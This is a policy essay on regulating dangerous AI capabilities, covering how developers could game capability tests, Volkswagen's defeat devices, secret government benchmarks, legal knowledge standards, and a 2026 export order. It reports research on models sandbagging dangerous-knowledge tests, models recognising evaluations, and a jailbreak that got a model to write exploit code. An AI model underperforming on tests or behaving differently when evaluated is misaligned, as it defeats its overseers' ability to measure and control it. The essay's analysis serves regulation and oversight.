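The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He warned that the stable statistical relationships central banks had found between the money supply and the rest of the economy would tend to collapse when officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

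Protocol P is a useful measure if models that solve more of its tasks also give novices more help. Researchers would establish that link by studying models whose developers had no reason to interfere with the link. The virus duty gives developers a reason, so the link may weaken even if the tasks stay the same.

Gaming means lowering a model's test score without a matching reduction in danger. If a developer removes virology papers from its training data to avoid the legal duty, and the model becomes less useful to a novice who wants to cause harm, the law has worked. The developer's motive may be the same in both cases, so a regulator learns more by checking what the model can still do than by asking why the developer acted.

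Filtering a model's training data or making the trained model forget facts would lower its score on Protocol P. In two experiments, filtering removed much of the ability, while the forgetting methods mostly hid it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts about biological threats. The model still lacked the knowledge after substantial retraining on such texts, although it could use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Deeb and Roger tested forgetting methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). When they retrained the models on some of the forgotten facts, the models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on others that nobody could have guessed from the first set.

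### What a low score is worth

Let G be what a developer gains by staying below the line, q the chance that the regulator discovers the gaming, and F the total cost to the developer if it does, including fines and lost customers. For a developer that cares only about money, gaming pays when

G > q × F.

Suppose, using invented figures, that under the virus duty the regulator takes three months to accept a model's safeguards, and each month of delay costs the developer $100 million. The gain from gaming the test, G, is then $300 million. If the regulator catches one case of gaming in ten, the penalty, F, must exceed $3 billion to make gaming unprofitable on average. The legislature can raise F in the statute, but the chance of detection, q, depends on whether anyone can tell gaming from an honest low score.

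| What the developer does | Honest version | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to score lower | The model gives novices less help with any question on the subject | The model fails the 100 tasks but answers similar questions from customers |
| Elicits little in the test | Testers try hard and find nothing more | Testers stop once the score looks safe |
| Chooses the checkpoint | The tested copy is the one that goes on sale | The developer tests an early copy and keeps training |
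| Sells a product just below the line | The product is weaker in use as well | Customers add a tool, sold separately, that restores the missing ability |

Weak elicitation is probably the most tempting of these because it requires no deception that an investigator could find in an email. A developer can assign two people to the test instead of ten. The effort setting alone greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, so a careless test could easily put a model on the wrong side of a cut-off.

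Staying just below a regulatory threshold is often legal, as it was for the modified Nvidia chips that led the Commerce Department to rewrite its export rule in 2023. The original rule's limits included one of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia's A800, made for Chinese customers, was as powerful at arithmetic as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It complied fully with the rule, but still gave Chinese buyers most of what the rule was meant to deny them.

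### What developers have done so far

In the clearest AI case of choosing a convenient version, the developer wanted a higher score. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered its ranking in second place, but the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released. The released version later ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta's, and LMArena disputed parts of their analysis, but nobody disputes that the two versions of Maverick were different.

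Experiments show that a developer could also game a test by lowering a model's score. Van der Weij and colleagues, in *AI Sandbagging* (2024), got models to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. A regulator who looked only at the general scores would have seen nothing unusual.

There seems to be no public case of a developer deliberately lowering a dangerous-capability score to escape a restriction. This is weak reassurance, because few laws have yet attached a burdensome restriction to such a score, so developers have had little to gain, and successful gaming would look like an ordinary low result. Evidence from benchmarks shows that companies choose favourable versions when a ranking matters to them, but not how often they would do so when the law forbids it and someone could get hurt.

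### Models that recognise a test

A score can also mislead even if the developer did not try to game the test. Models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than they would with a real user. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run.

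The 20.6% figure comes from one run of one model, and the tests looked for covert misbehaviour rather than knowledge of viruses, so it can't be assumed to hold for Protocol P. The researchers also relied on the model's written reasoning, so they may have missed cases in which it recognised a test without writing that it had. The result is still evidence that the problem can grow during training even when the developer isn't trying to cause it.

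When a trigger depends on one score, evaluation awareness matters mainly if the score is low, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't demonstrate one it lacks without cheating. In the earlier example of 100 models, the easy test identified all ten dangerous ones, and its errors cost $500 million. If two of the ten hid their abilities and passed as harmless, the cost would rise to $900 million.

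A drafter can allow for gaming by writing the law so that a high score triggers the duty but a low score does not rule it out. With a threshold of 60%, for example, the regulator could set aside a score of 40% if the model seemed to have recognised the test, or if volunteers did much better with the model than expected from its score. Developers would have less certainty, because a score of 59% would no longer guarantee that they could launch.

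### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently in its official test than in ordinary use, and the law they used did not depend on the test alone. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car's exhaust meets federal limits. In the main laboratory test, a driver follows a published schedule of speeds for about 11 miles while the car's driven wheels turn on rollers.

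From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

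The official test could not reveal this, and outsiders discovered it partly by accident. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The council expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the roads and instruments probably didn't cause the high readings. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a California laboratory.

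Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. Regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it gave an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, more than a year after the engineers published their results.

American law requires cars to pass a laboratory emissions test and also bans "defeat devices". If it had required only a passing result, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars complied. The EPA defines a defeat device as any design element that makes pollution controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. There are exceptions, such as when the official test substantially includes those conditions or when the engine needs protection from damage. The definition depends on what the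 software does to the controls, so it applies whether the software detects a test from the steering wheel or by some other method. Manufacturers must also disclose and justify such software when they apply for approval, so hiding it is a separate violation.

The ban did not deter Volkswagen. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion the year before, much of it to buy back cars. There had already been a large case in 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled claims that their engines polluted more on the highway than in the test. They paid civil fines of about $83 million for some 1.3 million engines, or about $64 an engine. In the formula, F was small (though the makers also had to spend much more on cleaner engines), and q was low as long as regulators relied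 on the laboratory.

Open wording also leaves room for disputes that can take years to settle. European law similarly bans defeat devices, with an exception for protecting the engine, and manufacturers argued that this exception covered software that weakened emissions controls in cold weather. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2022, nearly seven years after the emissions scandal began, that a Volkswagen system that worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius was a defeat device.

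### Hidden tasks and unannounced variation

After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests to the standard ones, using driving patterns it would not disclose in advance, though the legal limit stayed public. The European Union began to require measurements on real roads, where traffic and weather differ between drives.

An AI regulator could similarly keep a set of unpublished tasks and compare a model's results on them with its results on the published ones. Suppose a model scores 55% on the 100 tasks of Protocol P and 69% on 100 hidden tasks of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference is

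√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100 + 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 percentage points. The gap of 14 points is about twice that, which is enough to justify an investigation but hardly enough to accuse anyone of cheating. With 400 tasks in each set, the same gap would be about four times the standard error and very unlikely to be luck. The regulator would first have to show, on reference models that nobody had reason to tamper with, that the two sets really are equally difficult.

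Hidden tasks protect best against training aimed at particular questions. If a developer has suppressed the model's answers on the whole subject, the model does badly on both the public and the hidden tasks, so comparing the scores won't reveal the suppression. Hidden tasks also become less secret with use. A developer that runs the test on its own computers can record the questions, and a task that hundreds of models have attempted is unlikely to stay secret.

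Choosing tasks at random for each test makes a small bank of tasks last longer. If a regulator with 1,000 tasks drew 100 at random for each model, a developer who had seen one draw would recognise about ten tasks in the next. But some draws would be easier than others, so one model could score above 60% and an equally capable one below it. The regulator can reduce this variation by drawing fixed numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. Even when tasks are secret and vary between tests, a model can still recognise that it is being tested, because a new question can still look like a test question.

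### Tests run by government

If officials run the test, the developer can't choose how much effort to put into elicitation or report the lowest of several scores. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Government testers still depend on the developer for the right checkpoint, a version without refusals, and enough time. The West Virginia engineers, by contrast, could test cars that Volkswagen had already sold. An AI regulator could similarly buy access to a released model as an ordinary customer and check whether it matches the copy tested before launch. This would catch a developer that had swapped checkpoints, but only after the public had the model.

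The comparison with cars is weaker for measuring danger in real use. On any road, a portable meter can measure in grams the nitrogen oxides a car emits, which are the same pollutants the law limits. No instrument measures how much a model helps would-be virus makers among millions of customers. The nearest equivalent is a trial with volunteers, which is far slower and more expensive.

### A general ban on evasion

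The virus duty could include a clause, modelled on defeat-device rules, that forbids a developer to "train, configure or select a model so that its score on Protocol P materially understates the help it can give in foreseeable use". This would cover all four kinds of gaming in the table above, and new ones, without listing them. The statute could also require developers to disclose any training meant to change performance on the tested subject. An investigator who found undisclosed training would then not have to prove its purpose.

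Tax law has more experience with general clauses of this kind. The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, enacted in 2013, applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The wording repeats "reasonable" to protect a taxpayer if a reasonable person could defend the arrangement, even if the tax authority would not. An advisory panel gives an opinion before the authority can use the rule.

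A clause like this restores much of the uncertainty that Protocol P was supposed to remove, because it leaves unclear what counts as "materially" understating ability and how hard a developer must search for foreseeable uses. A developer that honestly filtered its data might fear being accused of gaming the test, so the clause should state that reducing a model's real ability is lawful.

The clause should also treat the score and the punishment separately. If a model held back on the test without the developer's knowledge, the regulator should be able to disregard the score and apply the duty, because the model is just as dangerous. A fine for deception makes sense only if the developer knew or should have known. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so a prosecutor could look for emails about it, but a model's tendency to hold back might leave no similar evidence.

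### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has gone further than hiding tasks by classifying its hacking benchmark. President Trump ordered the benchmark in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop it and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to consult the National Cyber Director and other officials before deciding whether a model qualifies.

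The same section called for a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. These partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for releasing models, and it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

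Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but the administration didn't publish the final version. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official explained only that the government wouldn't necessarily broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

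Officials went through the text with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the meeting, who said the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs and limited employee access. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, adds that attendees could not scan or photograph the document and had to rely largely on memory. One source paraphrased the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

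If the benchmark is secret, the companies seem to face a vague standard, much like the knowledge clause, even though the benchmark itself is presumably exact. But a court can explain what a knowledge clause means and publish its reasons.

On 3 December officials met six companies to discuss a separate agreement, the voluntary accord on internal controls that Trump and the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but doesn't mention the framework. No publication of the framework had been found by early December.

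### The case for secrecy

Tasks that measure hacking ability may be sensitive. A realistic test could include weaknesses that nobody has fixed, or reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most useful. One Semafor columnist argues that early knowledge of what new models can do could be strategically valuable for both attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep it private anyway. The columnist also doubts that there is much to hide, because private companies know far more about AI safety than the government does.

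Secret tasks also make gaming harder. Developers can't train a model to fail questions they have never seen, and they can't choose the harness because officials run the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early checkpoints. If companies comply, they also have less choice over which checkpoint is tested.

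But a developer that dislikes the scheme has easier options than gaming the score. It can decline to take part or, if the reported definition is right, publish the model's weights, because the framework excludes open models however good they are at hacking. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the scheme relies on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. American companies may feel less free to refuse, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nineteen days in June, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts. Such pressure may keep companies in the scheme whether or not the test is secret.

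Keeping the threshold secret also prevents a developer from deliberately stopping just below it. But the largest companies may be able to estimate the threshold by asking the government about several unreleased models. Suppose a developer believes the threshold lies within a 40-point range on its own internal test. A yes or no about a model in the middle of the range would halve it, and five such answers would narrow it to 40 ÷ 2⁵, or 1.25 points. In practice the developer would learn more slowly, since it won't have a model at every midpoint and its own test only approximates the NSA's. A small company that asks once a year would learn very little.

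### The critics' case

Smaller companies already complain about this imbalance. Nolan reports that they fear customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval, and Semafor reports concern that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer for a review they know little about. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, warn that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them. They accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operating details, which Congress also needs to write a law on the subject.

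Secrecy also removes the kind of check that exposed Volkswagen. The engineers in West Virginia knew the legal limit and could compare it with their road measurements. If both the limit and the test had been classified, they could not have told whether the cars were breaking the law. Outsiders would similarly struggle to find a mistake in the NSA's benchmark. OpenAI and Epoch found faults in a large share of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and there is no reason to assume that government test-writers make fewer mistakes.

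The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would fix part of the problem without publishing anything, but the centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they may hesitate to contradict it.

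### Publishing the threshold and hiding the tasks

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She proposes that the government publish the kinds of ability that lead to a designation, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director reaches a decision. The government would also publish a screen, based on computing power or capability and updated as the technology changes, so that developers could predict before training ends whether they face a review. The tests themselves would stay classified. Developers would get written reasons and an appeal, and they could release the model if officials had not decided by the deadline.

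Publishing the threshold but keeping the test questions secret resembles what the EPA did with its undisclosed driving patterns. It keeps most of the protection against gaming, because a developer that knows the threshold still can't rehearse the questions. It would also let outsiders argue about whether the threshold is right.

However, the export rules that De Mooy cites as a precedent are easier to publish. An engineer can read the length of an encryption key from a product's design, and a gram of nitrogen oxides is the same amount wherever a car is tested. But a score of 60% on hidden tasks means nothing to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. To give developers real notice, the government would also have to release sample tasks and the scores of several models already on the market. A company whose new model clearly beats one that scored 55% would then know to expect a review.

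A threshold stated in words could give similar notice. The government might announce that it will review any model that can break into a small company's network without human help in at least three of ten attempts. A developer could build its own simulated network, run the attempts and get a rough answer, while the NSA kept its version secret. The two networks would differ, and a model that succeeded twice on one might succeed four times on the other. That margin is tolerable for a voluntary 30-day review, and a cautious developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If a law used the same threshold to ban a release, the developer would need to see enough of the classified test to contest the result.

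## How a regulator or court decides that a model is known to be dangerous

A developer that contests a restriction under the knowledge clause will argue about whether its model "is known, or should be known, to give such help", rather than about a test's harness or token budget. A statute that restricted any model "known to be dangerous" would leave even more open to dispute, because the phrase doesn't settle who must know, when, with what certainty, on what evidence, or how dangerous the model must be.

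Whose knowledge counts matters because a company's employees know different things. One biologist may have seen the model correct a procedure for growing a virus, while a product manager knows that thousands of amateurs ask it about biology. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed jurors to combine what different employees knew when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for not reporting a customer's large cash withdrawals. A statute could instead depend on what the regulator knows, and then the developer's ignorance would be no defence.

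How sure the regulator must be depends on what mistakes cost. At the invented figures used earlier, missing a dangerous model costs $200 million and wrongly holding back a harmless one costs $10 million. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, holding it back is the cheaper choice when

p × 200 > (1 − p) × 10, which means p > 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%.

Civil courts usually require proof that something is more likely than not, and the word "known" suggests an even higher standard. Under either standard, a regulator would have to allow the release of a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, even if the expected cost of releasing it was $60 million and the cost of holding it back was $7 million. Drafters can avoid this by requiring the regulator to prove only a given level of risk, such as at least a one-in-twenty chance that the model is dangerous. The regulator may be quite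 certain of that risk without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

The statute must also specify whether the regulator may rely on a rival's complaint, or on an intelligence report that it won't show the developer. Timing matters most for models with published weights, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. The law also needs to define how much added risk counts as dangerous. If a model's help doubles an amateur's chance of growing a virus from 1% to 2%, a court could reasonably call that increase either dangerous or trivial.

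### What legislators have written

AI laws and bills mostly refer to risk instead of using the word "known". Executive Order 14110 covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the order covered such a model even if the developer had added safeguards. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed that year barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

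Other drafts have set both lower and higher thresholds. The first version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, exempted a developer from many duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let a judge stop a model only for an "imminent" threat on about the same scale as SB 53's, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Evidence that meets one of these standards could easily fall far short of another.

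### Four tests on one set of facts

Suppose a developer runs a quick test of its new model under Protocol P in March, and the model scores 48%. In April a biologist on its staff emails a manager to report that the model, using a search engine, found and fixed mistakes she had planted in a procedure for growing a listed virus. She wants a trial with volunteers, which would cost $2 million. The manager refuses, and the company releases the model in June.

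In September a university publishes its own trial, in which 40 novices try to grow a harmless stand-in virus, 20 with the model and 20 without it. The table gives two possible outcomes. In both, 4 people succeed without the model. With it, 12 succeed in the first outcome and 5 in the second.

| The duty applies if | On release day in June | After the 12-to-4 result | After the 5-to-4 result |
|---|---|---|---|
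| The developer actually knows of the danger | No; one employee's suspicion isn't knowledge | Yes, from September | No |
| The developer should have known | Nobody can say yet | Yes, and the June release was probably a breach | No, since nobody can show that there was anything to know |
| The danger is a foreseeable risk | Yes, because of the email | Yes | It did in June; the regulator may now lift it |
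| The developer hasn't shown the model to be safe | Yes; 48% in a quick test proves little | Yes | Yes; the trial was too small |

A rule that covers developers that should have known their model was dangerous is awkward, because whether it applies on release day depends on the result of a trial that nobody has run. The developer therefore can't know whether it is breaking the law. A foreseeable-risk test avoids this problem because a court judges the decision to release by what the developer could see at the time. But people can foresee some misuse of almost any capable model, so this test works only if the statute also requires the risk to reach a certain size.

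The reversed test, "not shown to be safe", protects the public best while the evidence is thin, but it may be very hard for a developer to satisfy. In the 5-to-4 result, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −21 to +31, so the trial can't rule out a large effect. If the regulator wanted proof that the model adds less than 10 percentage points to a success rate of 20%, a model that adds nothing would need a trial with about 275 people in each group to have a 90% chance of passing. This estimate uses the earlier formula for trial sizes.

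### The incentive not to test

If only actual knowledge counts, the manager who refused the trial made a sound commercial decision. Suppose the trial had a 10% chance of revealing a danger, and that the delay would then have cost the company $300 million, as in the earlier example. The expected cost of running it was

$2 million + 10% × $300 million = $32 million.

If a law imposes duties only on companies that know their model is dangerous, a developer faces no penalty for skipping a test that might reveal the danger. The law then favours developers that employ no biologists or train their staff not to put concerns in emails.

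Courts have a partial remedy in the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing what they took care not to find out. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court limited the doctrine to defendants who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, so it doesn't cover a manager who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous.

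Under the words "should be known" in the knowledge clause, the law also treats the developer as knowing whatever a careful company would have found out, which is called constructive knowledge. To punish the manager's decision to skip the trial, the regulator must discover that the model is dangerous and then prove that a careful company would have run the trial. If the regulator does both for half of the dangerous models, a developer that skips the trial pays in 5% of cases (10% × 50%), so the penalty must exceed $640 million for the trial to be worth running.

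A direct duty to test needs a much smaller penalty. A regulator is very unlikely to miss the absence of a trial report, so a fine of slightly more than $32 million would be enough. However, the duty requires only a report, so the developer may run a small trial or give the volunteers poor instructions. The regulator will soon want to specify the number of volunteers, the length of the trial and the tools provided, and the open standard will then depend on a named protocol.

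If developers have the burden of proof, they can't earn money from a model until they have tested it, so they are willing to pay for tests. But they still hope the tests will find no danger, so the regulator has to judge the quality of the tests. The regulator also needs enough staff to do this quickly, or harmless models will be delayed.

### New and listed chemicals

American chemicals law shows the effects of these choices over decades. When the EPA began reviewing new substances under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1979, about 62,000 were already on its list, and companies could go on making them. To restrict one, the EPA had to prove that it presented an unreasonable risk. Even to order tests, the agency generally had to find first that the substance "may present" such a risk or that many people came into contact with it, and it often needed data to make that finding. The Government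 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

For its first 40 years, the act did not reverse the burden of proof for new substances, although it treated them separately. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it began production, but it didn't have to test anything for the notice, and it could start if the EPA hadn't acted by the deadline. The same auditors found that only about 15% of notices contained any health or safety test data. Companies also had to report any information they obtained that suggested a substantial risk, which gave them another reason not to test. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on each new substance before production begins.

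An AI law could copy the separation and still produce very little information about new models if the regulator's silence counted as approval. The treatment of older products might matter less for AI than for chemicals, since customers drop old models within a year or two but may use a solvent for half a century. Published weights are an exception because they stay in use as long as anyone keeps a copy, and better tools can make them more dangerous.

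### Asbestos

A regulator can prove a danger and still lose in court, as the EPA did with asbestos. The agency spent ten years on a rule, issued in 1989, that would have banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

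The judges didn't doubt that asbestos causes cancer. But the statute required the EPA to show an "unreasonable risk", to support its case with substantial evidence, and to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. The court held that the EPA had gone almost straight to a ban without properly costing lighter measures, such as warning labels or controlled use, and had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes. For three groups of products (pipe, roofing shingles and coatings), the ban would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives.

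The EPA didn't try another ban this broad under the old wording. The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act and the final text of SB 1047 also used the phrase "unreasonable risk." Neither bill contained the "least burdensome" requirement, so the asbestos ruling wouldn't bind a court interpreting them. But "unreasonable" still suggests a comparison with alternatives. A developer would argue that stronger refusals or monitored access would have been enough, and the regulator would have to answer with evidence about each. The regulator would have less to prove under the virus duty because that duty only delays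 release until the safeguards are acceptable, which is a lighter measure than a ban.

### Defining a ban by its outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues that nobody could apply such a law until the harm had happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to apply it. She wants the law to name precursors, such as an AI's demonstrated ability to copy itself, deceive people or seize resources, and to attach strict liability to them.

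Hernandez's argument about timing is a good objection to a ban on AI that causes extinction, but a weaker one to a ban on AI that *could* cause it, because a regulator can find a risk before any harm occurs. Evidence of that risk is hard to get, since there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds, whereas an asbestos regulator can count the people who became ill.

Her legal examples also support open wording more than she suggests. She cites European data protection law, which lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. That law acts before the harm, as she wants, but it requires "appropriate" security, which is an open standard. She also cites the figures that inspectors use when they look for missing nuclear material, 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself forbids most countries to make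 "nuclear weapons" and doesn't define the term. Drafters could do the same for AI, with a prohibition in words and a set of numbers that inspectors use to decide where to look.

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the AI blogger tsvibt (2024) asks whether fuzzy definitions are a problem at all, since the law uses them constantly. Juries decide what a defendant intended, which nobody can observe, and American antitrust law depends on the phrase "restraint of trade". Hernandez replies that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but one mistake about extinction would be final. She also expects an AI ban to carry fines rather than prison, and companies to treat the fines as a business cost. She compares this to multinationals legally avoiding perhaps 80% of a tax.

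The tax comparison supports both sides. Companies that avoid tax legally often do it by exploiting exact rules, and Protocol P has the same weakness. A reader of Hernandez's essay who works in Tokyo responded that Japan's tax authority leaves some lines unclear on purpose, publishes answers to companies' questions, and refuses to be bound by an answer that somebody exploits in bad faith. This is one person's account, and the reader admits that such a system could become corrupt or unstable under less professional officials.

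Another reader proposed exact limits of the kind Hernandez asked for, including a ban on training models that developers expect to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4, which most people would now call obsolete, scored 86.4% in 2023, so this limit would cover far more than AI that could end humanity. The reader conceded that the limits might be too strict but preferred to err in that direction.

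Hernandez is right that the stakes are too high to learn from mistakes. That is a reason to act early and on weak evidence, which an official can do at least as well under an open standard as under a fixed one. It doesn't follow that anyone now knows which measurable ability comes just before a catastrophe.

### Fair notice

American courts strike down penal laws that ordinary people can't understand or that let officials enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for offenders whose past crimes presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was too much. The Court added that it didn't doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply terms such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually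 did.

A regulator that restricts a model for what it did in described tests has a stronger legal position than one that relies on an imagined typical model and typical criminal. Courts also tolerate vaguer wording when the consequence is a delay than when it is prison. The regulator can give developers clearer notice without committing to a named test by publishing examples of models it would and wouldn't restrict, and by giving reasons for each decision that later developers can learn from.

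Published reasons also make uneven enforcement easier to see. If the regulator restricts one company's model and leaves a rival's equally capable model alone, the first company can point to the reasons in the earlier decision instead of only suspecting bias. But a full process takes time. The EPA spent ten years on its asbestos rule, and even a six-month hearing would take up much of a frontier model's commercial life. Officials who fear an imminent attack will look for a power they can use the same day.

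### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic had released two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence before letting foreign nationals anywhere in the world use either model, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its 30 June post *Redeploying Fable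 5* (2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company privately that it needs an export licence, without publishing a rule or inviting public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

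The letter relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) believed the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation about goods that might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia.

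News reports disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. The Reuters article says he cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, while *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. He seems to have named the kind of risk that the regulation covers without offering any facts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he didn't identify any military-intelligence use of the models, and that he barred all foreign nationals although the regulation concerns only certain countries.

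Lawyers also doubted that letting someone use a model counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

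In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's position at least plausible, because export law also covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. The Harvard essay responds that Lutnick's letter placed controls on the models rather than on particular answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

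### The evidence

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several weaknesses in software and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them.

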